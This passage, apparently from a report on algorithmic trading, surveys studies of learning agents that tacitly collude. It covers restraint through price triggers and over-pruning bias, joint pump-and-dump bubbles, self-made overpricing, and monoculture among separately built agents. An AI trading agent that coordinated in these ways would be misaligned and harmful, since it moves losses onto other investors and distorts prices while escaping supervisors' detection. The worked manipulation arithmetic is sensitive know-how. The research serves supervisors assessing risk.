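Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning agents would hold back under these conditions. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated their working paper without peer review in July 2025, while they were revising it for the *American Economic Review*.

They changed Kyle's market in two ways. First, they added information-insensitive investors, who ignore news about the asset and trade against price movements. Examples are pension funds hedging a risk and retail traders who expect prices to reverse. These investors sell ξ (xi) shares for every unit by which the price exceeds the asset's long-run average value, and buy at the same rate when it is below. Second, they made the market maker balance the cost of holding inventory against the cost of setting an inaccurate price. When ξ is large, the inventory cost dominates and price impact is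 close to 1/ξ. When ξ is small, the market maker mainly infers the asset's value from the order flow, much as it does in Kyle's model.

Each period has its own short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. An agent therefore can't buy in one period and sell in the next, which rules out a pump and dump. Only an agent's memory of the last price and value carries over. With 31 price levels, ten possible values in each of two periods and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. The agents coordinated better and earned more when Dou and colleagues gave them longer price histories or past order flows.

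The main experiments had two agents, and others had up to nine. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, and a session ended only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million consecutive periods. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

The researchers report profits on an index that is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. With two agents, ξ at 500 and very little noise, the index averaged about 0.75. This means the agents earned about 10 per cent more than competitors would, since even a perfect cartel earns only about an eighth more in this market. The index stayed above zero at every noise level and was highest when noise was either very low or very high, though the agents reached these high profits differently in the two cases.

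### Price-trigger strategies

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained in 1984 how firms that cannot observe each other could sustain a cartel. The firms hold back as long as the market price looks consistent with everyone holding back. If the price passes a threshold, they compete for a while and then hold back again.

Dou and colleagues adapted this idea to trading. If the asset is worth more than average, each speculator knows roughly what the price should be when all of them buy gently. A price far above that level suggests that someone bought more. The threshold for punishment has to be low enough that noise sometimes pushes the price past it, because a higher threshold would seldom catch cheating. Honest traders are therefore sometimes punished.

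They prove that such an equilibrium can exist only if ξ is large enough and noise is small enough. ξ matters because less noise does not always make the price more revealing. In Kyle's market, informed traders scale their orders to the noise to hide behind it, so halving the noise halves their orders and leaves the price as hard to read as before. Tran and Yu prove that in any market of Kyle's type, changing the amount of noise rescales every order but leaves every equilibrium, collusive or not, otherwise unchanged. When there are many information-insensitive investors, less noise does make the price more revealing, because these investors absorb large orders whether or not there is noise to hide behind.

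Q-learners do not reason about any of this. Dou and colleagues explain how they arrive at the same behaviour in several stages:

1. At first the agents mostly choose orders at random. Against a random rival, large orders earn more than small ones, so their Q-values rise.
2. As exploration fades, all the agents place large orders. The price moves strongly with the asset's value, profits fall, and the Q-values of large orders gradually fall with them.
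3. Occasional exploration then shows that small orders do better in one kind of situation, where the last price moved only moderately with the last value. If all the agents trade gently in that situation, the next price also moves moderately, so they stay in it and keep earning high profits. This raises the Q-values of small orders there.
4. After a strong price movement, large orders still look best. The agents therefore trade aggressively, which has the effect of a punishment even though no agent is trying to punish anyone.

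To check this account, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order after training the agents. A shock equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's average order had no effect on the agents' later trading. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all led to a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. As expected with a threshold, the response depended on whether the price crossed it and hardly at all on how far.

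The researchers also forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. It made a larger profit at the other's expense, but in the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The agent that had deviated took part in its own punishment because it saw the same price as its rival.

The most convincing check was to remove the last price from the information agents could use, while leaving everything else unchanged. The profit index fell to zero, so the agents' restraint depended on their ability to respond to that price. However, deviation tests by Tran and Yu cast doubt on how strongly Q-learners punish one another in trading.

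This market has so little noise that a rival's trades show up more clearly than they would in most real markets. With ξ at 500, a typical order is about 100 shares, while the noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the asset is worth one unit more than average and an agent switches from the cartel's order to the largest one available to it, the order flow rises by about 46 shares, or more than 450 standard deviations of noise.

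### Over-pruning bias

In the noisy version of the experiment, the noise orders had a standard deviation of 100, about the size of a typical order. The same switch added less than half a standard deviation to the order flow, so an agent could infer little from the last price about what its rival did. Price-trigger strategies disappeared, as the theory predicts. The agents still earned well above the competitive level because they had learned to avoid large orders.

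The cause is over-pruning bias, in which an agent underestimates an order size after bad luck and may abandon it for good, leaving the estimate uncorrected. Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders happen to sell while the agent buys, the agent makes an unusually large profit and overrates the order. It then keeps placing that order, and ordinary results gradually bring the estimate back down.

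A calculation for the market with unit variances, leaving later profits aside, shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the asset is worth one unit more than expected and the rival is holding back. Breaking ranks then earns 0.033 more on average than holding back. But profits are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.375 for breaking ranks and 0.25 for holding back. With the learning rate that Dou and colleagues use, 0.01, a Q-value reflects roughly the last 200 times the agent placed that order. The typical error in comparing the two orders is therefore about 0.032, which is about as large as the true difference in average profit. Even after long training, breaking ranks would look worse than holding back about 15 per cent of the time.

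Three results fit this explanation. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade aggressively in the noisy market, the other did not respond, although it had lost money. Making the agents more or less patient hardly changed their profits in the noisy market, whereas more patient agents colluded more in the quiet market, as expected if the threat of punishment sustains collusion. Among noisy markets, more noise raised the profit index rather than lowering it.

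Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at an IESE Business School workshop, describes the agents' caution as a form of risk aversion. He points to similar caution in other simulations, where Q-learning market makers do not undercut each other and Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often. Tran and Yu reproduced the bias in trading and removed it by letting agents update their estimates for orders they had not placed. This suggests that the noisy-market result depends on a correctable feature of how the agents learn.

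This kind of restraint requires only that the agents make the same mistake, not that they respond to each other. Aldridge explains that a market can produce accurate prices even when individual traders are naive, provided their errors are independent and cancel out. Agents that learn from similar data or run on the same model may make the same errors, which do not cancel out.

### Who pays

Both mechanisms make prices less accurate. On the day when both firms know the $10 stock is worth $11, competition would bring the average price to about $10.67, but a cartel would bring it only to $10.50. Investors who use the price to judge the company would be off by 50 cents instead of 33. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by the ratio of the variance of informed orders to the variance of noise orders. In this example, the cartel lowers that ratio by 44 per cent.

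Liquidity also falls. When informed traders hold back in Kyle's market and the market maker adjusts, λ rises from 0.471 to 0.5, so noise traders lose 6 per cent more on the same orders. In the simulations, Dou and colleagues measured liquidity by how little an extra noise order changes the market maker's inventory. They found that liquidity was lower when collusion was higher, under both mechanisms.

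Their accounts of profits and losses show which investors bear the cost. The market maker roughly breaks even in every case.

| Market | Source of restraint | Response to a forced deviation | Profit per agent | Losses of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many information-insensitive investors, little noise | Price-trigger strategies | Both agents trade aggressively | 54 | Information-insensitive investors: 108 |
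| Many information-insensitive investors, much noise | Over-pruning bias | None | 54 | Information-insensitive investors: 88; noise traders: 20 |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Over-pruning bias | None | 0.54 | Noise traders: 1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because investors who trade against better-informed rivals lose money even when those rivals compete. In the first two rows, each agent would have earned about 49 by competing, so collusion accounts for roughly a tenth of the other investors' losses. A supervisor would find it hard to detect a change of that size in one stock's trading records, although it could add up across many stocks and trades.

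### From pricing algorithms to trading algorithms

Research on this kind of collusion began with firms that sell products. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak reported in *Q-learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* that two simulated firms choosing how much to produce learned to restrict output without explicit punishment. Their setting resembles trading in that a trader also chooses a quantity and lets the market set the price.

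*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention. In it, Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and learned to keep them above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price. The rival retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices, according to the summary in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* by Koulouris and Campajola (2026). In a rerun by Tran and Yu, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the first agent had, and the original cut lost money.

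The market in those experiments was far easier to monitor than a financial one, because each agent could see its rival's last price and demand did not change at random. Dou and colleagues so tested whether the same behaviour would survive noise and a market maker that adapts to the agents. It survived in the form of price triggers only when noise was low.

Other researchers have studied market makers, which do set prices. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) describes simulations in which learning market makers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wider than competition would allow. In one of these studies, the result depended on the tick size, the smallest price step an exchange permits. The tick size determines how little a market maker must give up to undercut a rival, so an exchange may be able to influence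 coordination without knowing anything about the algorithms.

Lillo and Macrì studied order execution, which here means selling a large holding at the lowest cost. Two agents each had to sell 100 shares of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each agent gains by selling before the other. If both rush, they drive the price down early and sell the rest of their shares at a worse price. Their combined cost is lowest if each sells ten shares at every step. The agents were given only the time, the price and their own remaining shares, yet their total costs were close to those of this cooperative schedule and lower than those of the competitive one.

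Koulouris and Campajola tested whether punishment kept such agents from deviating. They trained ten pairs on a similar task and found that both agents in every pair beat the competitive benchmark, though none reached the cooperative benchmark. They then trained a new agent to exploit the pairs' average schedule and forced one of the original agents to copy the new agent's first trade. Over the next four steps, the other original agent sold faster than usual, which lowered the price. In every run, the lower price cost the deviating agent more than it had gained, at no material cost to the agent that responded.

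This is the clearest evidence of punishment between learning agents in a trading task. But the setting favoured punishment, since Koulouris and Campajola made random price movements practically zero so that responses would be easy to see. The agents also had to sell a fixed holding by a deadline, whereas speculators can stay out of the market. The study adds to the evidence that agents can coordinate in quiet markets, but for noisy markets the relevant evidence is still the results on over-pruning bias.

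### What a thin market changes

A thin market usually has few informed traders, which makes coordination easier. The temptation to cheat grows with the number of traders, as extending the calculation at the start of this section shows.

| Informed traders | Cartel profit relative to competition | Minimum weight on the next period's profit (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
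| 5 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.75 |

A larger cartel has more to gain, but each member's gain from leaving grows faster, so larger groups need more patient traders. The required patience is still modest with ten traders. In practice, large groups are more likely to have difficulty with learning and monitoring, since each trader's order is a smaller part of the total. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, the profit index fell as the number of agents rose towards nine, although in the quiet market it began to fall only from four agents onwards.

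*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning agents bidding in simulated power markets kept profits above competitive levels, particularly when the network was congested. Congestion stops distant generators from serving an area, so the few nearby ones face less competition. A small stock that only two or three firms follow resembles a congested area, though the comparison is loose because power stations have capacity limits that traders do not.

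How thinness affects monitoring is less clear. A rival's trades of a given size stand out more when few others are trading, but informed traders place smaller orders when there is less noise to hide them. In Kyle's market the two effects cancel exactly. Price triggers also need plenty of investors who trade against price movements, and a neglected stock often lacks them. The followers in the invented case did the opposite and bought as the price rose.

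In the $10 stock, noise orders have a standard deviation of 5,000 shares a day, while each firm in a cartel would order about 2,650 on a day when the shares are worth $11. Noise is almost twice as large as either firm's order, which makes this market noisier than the noisy one in the simulations. If the two agents held back in this stock, a shared learning bias would be a more plausible cause than a price trigger. A price trigger would be the more plausible cause in a market where a few firms trade with large, steady investors and there is little other activity.

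Thin markets also provide little data to learn from. If a stock trades ten times an hour, 20 million trades would take more than 1,200 years, so an agent could not learn to coordinate by trading that stock alone. It could learn in a simulator or in busier markets, then apply what it learned to the thin market. But a developer needs data to build a realistic simulator, and estimates of price impact in thin stocks are rough. The agent might therefore learn to coordinate in a market that differs from the one it enters, where its strategy might no longer work.

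### Objections and replies

Brown objects to the word "collusion", and the title of his column also claims that what the paper describes is just how markets work. A good argument for this view is that informed traders have always limited their orders to avoid moving the price against themselves, and nobody regards that as misconduct.

But the competitive benchmark already allows for this. A trader at 0.71 limits its orders as much as its own interest requires, and the profit index counts only restraint beyond that point. Ordinary caution also doesn't explain why the agents in the quiet market began to compete when they could no longer see the last price. Brown's description fits the noisy market better. Two agents that avoid large orders because of bad experiences behave much like two timid human traders, and a supervisor would struggle to say what either had done wrong.

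A separate dispute is whether agents would behave in live markets as they do in simulations. Goldstein expects that they would, and suggests that learning from stored results may lead to collusion more naturally than the way people form expectations. Most of the doubts concern the conditions agents would face in live markets.

Yang asks whether firms really train trading agents for so long, and whether they have enough observations. Dou and colleagues reply in part that hedge funds often train execution strategies in simulated markets before using them. The researchers' own experiments took up to six hours on 400 processor cores, which a trading firm could easily afford. More recent methods may also need much less experience. The pairs that Koulouris and Campajola trained made about 400,000 decisions each, compared with at least 20 million in the earlier simulations, but their task was simpler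 and had almost no noise.

Separate training is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. In all these experiments, the agents learned together, each adjusting to the other throughout training. Rival firms train their agents separately and would not normally let them practise against each other. A firm can build simulated rivals, but its agent then learns to coordinate with those rather than with the real ones. The agents could still learn together after entering the market if both firms let them keep adjusting, but only at the pace of live trading and with real money at stake.

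Another doubt arises because the 15 order sizes in the experiments of Dou and colleagues run only from just below the cartel's order to just above the competitive one. Two agents picking from this list at random would earn about 68 per cent of a cartel's extra profit, not far below the 75 per cent that trained agents earned in the quiet market. The quiet-market result is still credible, because agents with the same list but no access to the last price learned to compete. A high index in the noisy market is weaker evidence, since agents that had learned almost nothing would score nearly as well.

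Koulouris and Campajola let their agents choose any quantity within the limits of the task and still found high profits and punishment. Agents can therefore coordinate without being restricted to a short list of orders, at least in a quiet market.

Some economists think that most of these results are artefacts of learning. Lambin (2024), in *Less than Meets the Eye*, traces them to agents that explore at the same time and change their behaviour slowly. According to Lillo and Macrì, he finds that high prices and apparent punishment can emerge without one causing the other, even among agents with no memory or concern for the future. Other work in their review finds that more sophisticated algorithms stop colluding. Dou and colleagues disagree on this point, arguing that over-pruning comes from exploitation, on which all reinforcement learning relies. The correction that Tran and Yu applied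 suggests that better design can remove the bias in at least some cases. A firm would have a reason to make that correction, since its agent is passing up profitable trades. If only one firm did so, it would gain at the other's expense, which would give the other a reason to follow.

The last objection is that real markets don't stay the same for millions of periods, as simulated ones do. Some evidence suggests that coordination can survive a change. Lillo and Macrì trained agents at one level of volatility and tested them at another, and the agents' costs stayed below the competitive level. Dou and colleagues let the market maker keep re-estimating its pricing rule, and they report similar results when the market maker also used Q-learning.

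These tests leave the other investors unchanged. In the quiet-market experiment, the information-insensitive investors lose money in every period but never trade less, and no new speculator arrives to share the profits. In a real market, investors who keep losing may leave, which would also remove the conditions that price triggers need. New competitors are less likely to enter a small stock, where the total profit may not cover the cost of entry, so coordination there may last longer once it has formed, even though the agents would find it harder to learn.

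## Judging whether planning agents will drive a price up and down together

Agents that jointly hold back their trading move a price less than competing agents would, but a pump and dump requires pushing the price above fundamental value. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1990) explains why well-informed traders might do this when other investors chase trends.

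Their model runs in three stages:

1. Informed speculators learn before anyone else that a share is worth more than its price. They buy, and the price rises.
2. Everyone else learns the news. Positive-feedback investors buy because the price rose in stage 1, and the speculators sell to them.
3. The share pays out what it is worth, and the price returns to that value.

Suppose the news adds $1 to the value of a $10 share. For every dollar the price rose in stage 1, positive-feedback investors buy f shares in stage 2. For every dollar by which the price exceeds fundamental value, all the other investors together sell g shares. If the speculators are certain of the news, they bid the price up to its stage 2 level straight away, since at any lower price they could buy more and be sure of a profit. Call the total rise r. Purchases equal sales when f × r = g × (r − 1), which gives

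r = 1 / (1 − f/g).

If the trend-chasers respond half as strongly as everyone else, r is $2 and the price peaks at $12, a dollar above what the share is worth. If they respond three quarters as strongly, it peaks at $14. Without informed speculators, the price would not move in stage 1, the trend-chasers would have nothing to follow, and the price would go straight to $11.

The speculators in this model do not collude. Each is too small to move the price alone and buys because it expects the trend-chasers to follow. A bubble by itself is therefore not evidence of coordination, and the price that a pair of planning agents produces should be compared with the price competing traders would have produced, rather than with fundamental value. Competition also leaves the speculators little to gain. They pay the peak price in stage 1, so they earn nothing on the rise and profit only by selling short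 at the top.

### The race to sell

A few large traders have more to gain from acting together because the followers each one attracts will buy from all of them. In the example of the $2.00 share, one trader bought 20,000 shares, which led followers to buy 30,000. If that ratio holds, an agent that buys 10,000 shares alone leads followers to buy 15,000 and makes $1,500. Two agents that each buy 10,000 lead followers to buy 30,000 and make $3,000 each, provided they also sell together.

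Selling together is difficult. The two agents have paid an average of $2.10 a share, and the price has reached $2.50. The table shows what each earns before trading costs, depending on how they sell.

| Order of sales | Agent A's profit | Agent B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B sell in step | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| A sells everything, then B does | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| A sells, followers sell 10,000 shares, then B sells | $3,500 | $1,500 |

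In each of the first two rows, the agents make $6,000 between them, so the $500 A gains by going first comes from B. In the last row, A's sale also prompts some of the followers to sell, which reduces the agents' joint profit by $1,000.

A plan that suits both agents at the start no longer suits either when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. But A can also lose by selling too early. If B waits for the peak, A gains 5 cents a share by selling alone instead of alongside B, but gives up whatever the remaining followers would have added to the price. With λ at $0.00001, waiting is better as long as more than 5,000 shares of follower buying are still to come.

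B can make the same calculation. If A expects B to sell when 5,000 shares of buying remain, A does better by selling slightly earlier, and B then does better by selling earlier still. If both keep reasoning this way, there is no moment at which both are willing to hold, so neither has a reason to buy in the first place. Fast trading makes this form of coordination harder because it lets each agent sell just before the other. If they could trade only once a day, at a common price, and followers bought more than 5,000 shares a day, neither would gain by selling a day before the other.

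Repetition could also keep the agents cooperating. Suppose B never joins A again after A sells first, and A can then earn only $1,500 an episode by itself. Selling first would gain A $500 now but lose it $1,500 in every later episode, so A should wait if it values the next episode's profit at more than a quarter of the same profit today. That threshold is lower than the 53 per cent needed for restraint, but restraint earns a profit in every period, whereas pumps happen only at intervals. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 a day, like the Q-learner in the earlier example, would need the next episode to come within about 27 trading days.

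The threat of punishment is also weak, especially if no large bubble forms. Suppose A buys 10,000 shares at an average of $2.05, and B then buys 10,000 at an average of $2.15, taking the price to $2.20. A sells before any followers arrive and makes $1,000. B can respond only by selling too, which takes the price back to $2.00 and costs B $1,000. A no longer holds any shares, so the fall doesn't hurt it. In a market where traders hold back, B can punish A by trading aggressively the next day, because A will be trading on new information then. In a pump and dump, B's selling hurts A only while A still has shares to sell at an inflated price.

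### What the planning agents did

Dou sets out these two obstacles in a working paper with Goldstein and Ji on AI planning. Its model market has positive-feedback investors, a few large speculators who know the asset's fundamental value, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to stop a bubble. The researchers first showed mathematically that such a market has equilibria in which the speculators jointly create a bubble and profit from it. They then replaced the speculators with learning agents to see whether the agents would find such an equilibrium.

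The agents, which never communicated, did find one. In Goldstein's description, a typical episode begins with a real increase in the asset's value. The agents buy together and push the price well above the new value, then sell until the price returns to it. They profit from momentum traders in both phases. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the reversal crash-like and says prices became more volatile. The agents could also create negative bubbles by pushing the price too low and then buying back.

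The planning module seems to have made this possible. A reactive Q-learner has trouble discovering a scheme that costs money early and profits late, because it updates each table entry using only the immediate profit and its estimate for the next situation. Suppose a scheme takes ten steps and pays only at the last step. The first successful run raises only the entry for the last step, the second begins to raise the entry before it, and the opening purchase gets no credit until the tenth. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the opening purchase needs roughly a hundred successful runs to get half the credit it deserves. Meanwhile, buying at rising prices looks like a mistake, and the agent may well stop doing it.

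A planning agent can predict how many followers its purchases will attract, so it can value the whole sequence without first completing it many times. Goldstein, who also calls the method coupled Q-learning, reports that the planning agents traded differently from both competing speculators and reactive Q-learners. They were therefore not just following the competitive path, which can produce a bubble by itself.

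According to Dou, the agents coordinated through "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein likens these to the price triggers that support restraint but notes that a manipulated price path takes more to sustain. One reason is that the same price means different things at different times. For the $2.00 share, a price of $2.20 is on course while the agents are still buying. If they have finished buying and followers should have taken it to $2.50, $2.20 suggests that someone has already sold. To distinguish these cases, a rule would have to depend on the price's path so far as well as its latest value.

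Rules of this kind would be hard to use in a noisy stock. In the $10 stock, where each agent held 5,000 shares, the price falls by 50 cents if A sells early, which is also the standard deviation of an ordinary day's noise. The table shows how well B could monitor A by reacting whenever the price ends a day too far below its expected path.

| B reacts if the price is below its path by | Chance of catching an early sale | Chance of a false alarm during ten honest days |
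|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50% | 82% |
| $1.00 | 16% | 21% |

A has to sell everything at once, so an early sale is easier to notice than cheating on restraint, where the same one-standard-deviation rule caught only 23 per cent of cases. But noise has many chances to set off the trigger during a two-week build-up, and by the time B notices a real sale, A already has its money. Joint pumps should therefore be more likely in less noisy markets, or over periods much shorter than two weeks.

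The order-execution experiments offer some independent evidence that learning agents can hold back from selling first. However, Lillo and Macrì found no direct evidence that the agents rewarded or punished each other, and they decline to call the behaviour tacit collusion in the strict sense. Koulouris and Campajola did find punishment in a similar game, but with almost no noise. Neither game had followers who might panic, and the agents started with shares to sell, so they never had to rely on each other enough to buy.

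Dou's study is the closest research to the invented case, but its simulated speculators amplified real news, and the invented case had none. De Long's formula gives no bubble without news, because competing speculators then have nothing to buy ahead of. If the two firms' agents created the price rise deliberately, they did something more ambitious than the behaviour Goldstein describes. They might instead have been herding, with trend-chasers driving the rest of the rise.

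The simulated result also depends on how many investors chase trends. The agents settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong. Dou and Goldstein summarise this condition without a threshold and give no figures for the agents' profits or the size of the bubbles, so a supervisor can't yet use the study to tell which stocks are at risk. De Long's ratio of f to g is a rough substitute, since a bubble grows quickly as the ratio approaches one. Estimating it would require records of how different groups of investors traded after past price rises.

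### Overpricing without followers

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes another way for learning agents to inflate a price, without trend-chasers or a crash. Its market has two agents, each representing one side of the market. The market maker sets how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and the market taker decides how much to trade. Both own cash and shares, and each tries to increase the market value of its holdings.

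Every trade takes place at the price it produces, which is also the expected price in the next period. Neither agent therefore expects to gain or lose on the shares that change hands. What remains is the effect on the shares each already owns:

expected gain = expected price change × shares held.

Suppose the taker holds 60,000 shares of the $2.00 stock and the maker holds 40,000. A trade that raises the price by 2 cents makes the taker $1,200 richer and the maker $800 richer. The proof splits these gains into a shared part, $1,000 for each, and a competitive part, which adds $200 to the taker's gain and takes $200 from the maker's. Each agent's gain is a fixed fraction of the pair's total gain, so both benefit when the price rises, as long as both own shares. If only the competitive part counted, a market in which trades did not move the price would be an equilibrium.

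The agents learn by gradient ascent, a method in which a program repeatedly adjusts each of its settings a little in the direction that raises its payoff. On average, a trade changes the price by the proportion

q × m₁k₁ − (1 − q) × m₂k₂.

Here q is the probability that the taker buys rather than sells. The maker controls m₁ and m₂, which set how strongly purchases and sales move the price. The taker controls k₁ and k₂, which increase with the size of its purchases and sales.

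Raising m₁ or k₁ makes the price rise faster, so the maker lets purchases move the price further and the taker buys more. Raising m₂ or k₂ makes the price fall, so both agents reduce them. The main idea of the proof is that m₁k₁ therefore keeps growing while m₂k₂ shrinks towards zero. After a finite number of steps, purchases must raise the price more than sales lower it, and further learning can't reverse this. In simulations, Foscari and colleagues started the agents from many settings, including some that pushed the price down, and the agents always moved towards settings that inflated it.

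The agents thus create for themselves the uneven price impact that, in Allen and Gorton's model, came from the behaviour of other investors.

The result does not require a thin market. Foscari and colleagues prove that it holds even with tight limits on price impact and trade size, although overpricing then builds up slowly. If each purchase raises the price by 0.01 per cent, sales have no effect and half of all trades are purchases, the price will be about 65 per cent above its fundamental value after 10,000 trades. That many trades might take a day in a busy stock, but more than half a year in one that trades ten times an hour.

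These gains exist mostly on paper. The two agents' combined cash never changes, so they cannot both sell at the inflated price. In the simulations, the number of shares they traded fell towards zero as the price climbed. A pump and dump transfers cash from followers to manipulators, whereas here the inflated price harms outsiders who rely on it, such as a lender that accepts the shares as collateral. Foscari and colleagues give the example of farmers who plant too much wheat because its price has risen for no good reason.

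The model's result depends heavily on several assumptions. The taker buys with the same probability however overpriced the share becomes, and nobody compares the price with what the share is worth. The model also rules out borrowing and short selling, on the grounds that such positions cancel out across the whole market. They do cancel out in total, but leaving them out hides a conflict of interest. If the agents on one side of a real market were mostly short, they would want the price to fall, and the shared incentive would disappear.

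Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept rather than a forecast that prices will rise without limit. They call the result tacit collusion in one version of their paper and persistent overpricing in another. Persistent overpricing is the better name, because the two agents are on opposite sides of the market rather than rivals, and neither has to give up an immediate gain or be deterred by punishment.

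The model predicts that learning agents will inflate the prices of shares and commodities but not those of derivatives. Every long position in futures and options has a matching short one, so traders as a group have no net holding that gains value when the price rises. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing a share with a futures contract on the same share after learning agents began trading both, but they would first have to find out who uses such agents.

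### How well the results would hold up

In a real market, followers can learn too. In the $2.00 example, they paid about $70,500 for their shares and lost $6,000, or 8.5 per cent. If a tenth of them gave up after each episode, the agents' profit before costs would halve in about seven episodes. With the $2,000 of trading costs assumed earlier, the scheme would stop being profitable after eleven. Followers who stayed might also learn to sell sooner, leaving the agents less time to sell their own shares. The risk is therefore greatest where new investors keep arriving, or where an agent can move from one stock to another before the followers recognise the pattern.

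Some followers will be programs. A reactive Q-learner, for example, can become a trend-chaser because a price rise after it buys increases its estimate of what buying is worth. A planning agent could then exploit simpler agents as well as people. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, simulated markets of traders built on language models and found that changing the traders' instructions could amplify or suppress particular habits, with a large effect on the size of bubbles. The strength of feedback trading may therefore depend partly on how firms write their prompts, and a widely used prompt could increase it in many stocks at once.

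Giving arbitrageurs more capital lowers the peak price a lot when a bubble would otherwise be big. In De Long's model, the $10 share peaks at $14 after $1 of good news if the ratio f/g is 0.75. Doubling the number of shares that other investors sell for each dollar of overpricing halves the ratio and lowers the peak to $11.60. Doubling that number again lowers the peak only to about $11.23.

This works only if the new money is used to trade against the bubble. The speculators in De Long's model also know what the share is worth, but they buy anyway because they expect to sell to trend-chasers at a good price. When their information is certain, the price peaks at the same level whether there are few or many of them. An arbitrage fund that detects the agents' buying early may also buy. It would then compete with the agents to sell first, which would reduce their profit but not protect the traders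 who follow the trend. If a thinly traded stock is expensive to short, buying may be the fund's only way to profit.

Coordinating sales becomes harder as more agents join. The table shows the same 20,000 shares of the $2.00 stock divided equally among different numbers of agents, again with a peak price of $2.50.

| Agents | Profit each, selling in step | Profit of the first to sell | Profit of the last to sell |
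|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| 5 | $1,200 | $1,520 | $880 |
| 10 | $600 | $780 | $420 |

With two agents, the first to sell earns 17 per cent more than it would by selling in step with the other. With ten agents it earns 30 per cent more, and its sale moves the price by only 2 cents, which the others would hardly notice. Dou's simulations had only a few speculators, and a thin stock is likely to have few as well. But a profitable pattern in public price data could attract newcomers, which would buy during the rise and sell whenever it suited them.

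Foscari and colleagues leave the case of several makers and takers to future work. In their model, raising the price costs nothing, so extra shareholders would not weaken the incentive to do it. They would weaken it if trading had costs. Suppose it costs $100 to raise the price of the $2.00 share by 2 cents. An agent with 50,000 shares would gain $1,000 and still profit after paying the $100, but one with 1,000 shares would gain only $20 and would leave it to others. Market makers that try to end each day with no shares have little to gain from overpricing. The incentive would be strongest in a small company owned mostly by a few funds, if those funds also used learning agents to trade its shares.

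## Checking whether separately built agents will act alike

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents learned together, but rival firms build and train theirs separately. If separately built agents still behave the same way, they might coordinate as soon as they trade in the same market, without a long period of joint training. An assessor therefore needs to know what the agents have in common and whether their shared behaviour is profitable.

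### Routes to similar behaviour

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes conformity, in which agents influence one another as they interact, from monoculture, in which they start out alike because of how people specified them. Monoculture is the concern with separately built agents because it requires no contact between them.

| What the agents share | Why they may act alike | What an assessor can find out |
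|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Copies of one language model have the same knowledge and blind spots | Each firm knows its model and version; an exchange sees only the orders |
| Training data | Models that learned from the same text or price history may repeat the same mistakes | Firms can list their price data and simulators; language-model developers seldom disclose their training text |
| Learning method and objective | Programs that pursue the same reward in the same way may settle on the same strategy | The code shows the reward, the learning rate and how quickly exploration fades |
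| Vendor | One supplier may provide the model, the data feed and the instructions | Contracts name the supplier, and the supplier knows its other customers |
| Market signals | Agents that read the same news and prices may react at the same moment | Data subscriptions, and the timing of orders after news |

Knowing which model each agent runs on is only weak evidence of whether the agents will act alike. The trading agents in *TrustTrade* (2026) all ran on GPT-4o-mini, yet they often made different decisions in identical market conditions, and their returns varied widely. They received different data and took different numbers of analysis steps before trading. Agents that run on different models can also behave similarly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites findings that the stock-price predictions of eight language models move together, and that sharing a prompt concentrates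 trading agents' actions.

Measuring the similarity directly is more reliable. An assessor can replay the same recorded trading days to each agent separately and calculate the correlation between their orders. No agent sees another's trades, so any resemblance must come from their design or from the market data. If the agents become more alike when they trade together in a simulator, the extra similarity comes from their interaction. Recorded prices don't respond to an agent's orders, however, so an assessor can learn little from a replay about strategies that depend on moving the price.

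*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) suggests a related check for a single firm. It describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, and warns that a shared language model could turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". Rerunning the system with a mixture of models would show how much the result depends on the model.

### How similarity can replace communication

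Suppose the two firms both know that the $10 stock is worth $11. If they run copies of one program on the same data, B's order will change whenever A's does. Let r be the number of shares that B adds for each share that A adds. If both firms take this link into account, each orders

1 / [(3 + r)λ]

shares. With r at 0, this is the competitive order of 3,536. With r at 0.5 it falls to about 3,030, and with r at 1 it is 2,652, the cartel order. Perfect copies could therefore reach the cartel benchmark in a single day without any threat of punishment, because neither could break ranks alone.

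A learning agent would discover the link between its orders and its rival's only if they changed together during training. Q-learners explore independently, so when one happens to try a larger order, the other's order usually stays the same. Two copies that learn this way therefore have no reason to settle on the cartel order. Even in the competitive benchmark, two identical firms place identical orders.

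A language model could instead reason that its rival is probably a copy and will reach the same conclusion, but on a real exchange it would have little evidence for this. Traders there normally receive no information about one another's identity, model or reasoning, and neither do the simulated agents in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026).

Similarity could also help with the race to sell, in which each agent has a reason to sell just before the other. Copies that apply the same rule to the same prices will sell at the same time without having to trust each other. But if the rule is to sell at the first small dip, both may sell before any followers arrive, and then they only break even before costs.

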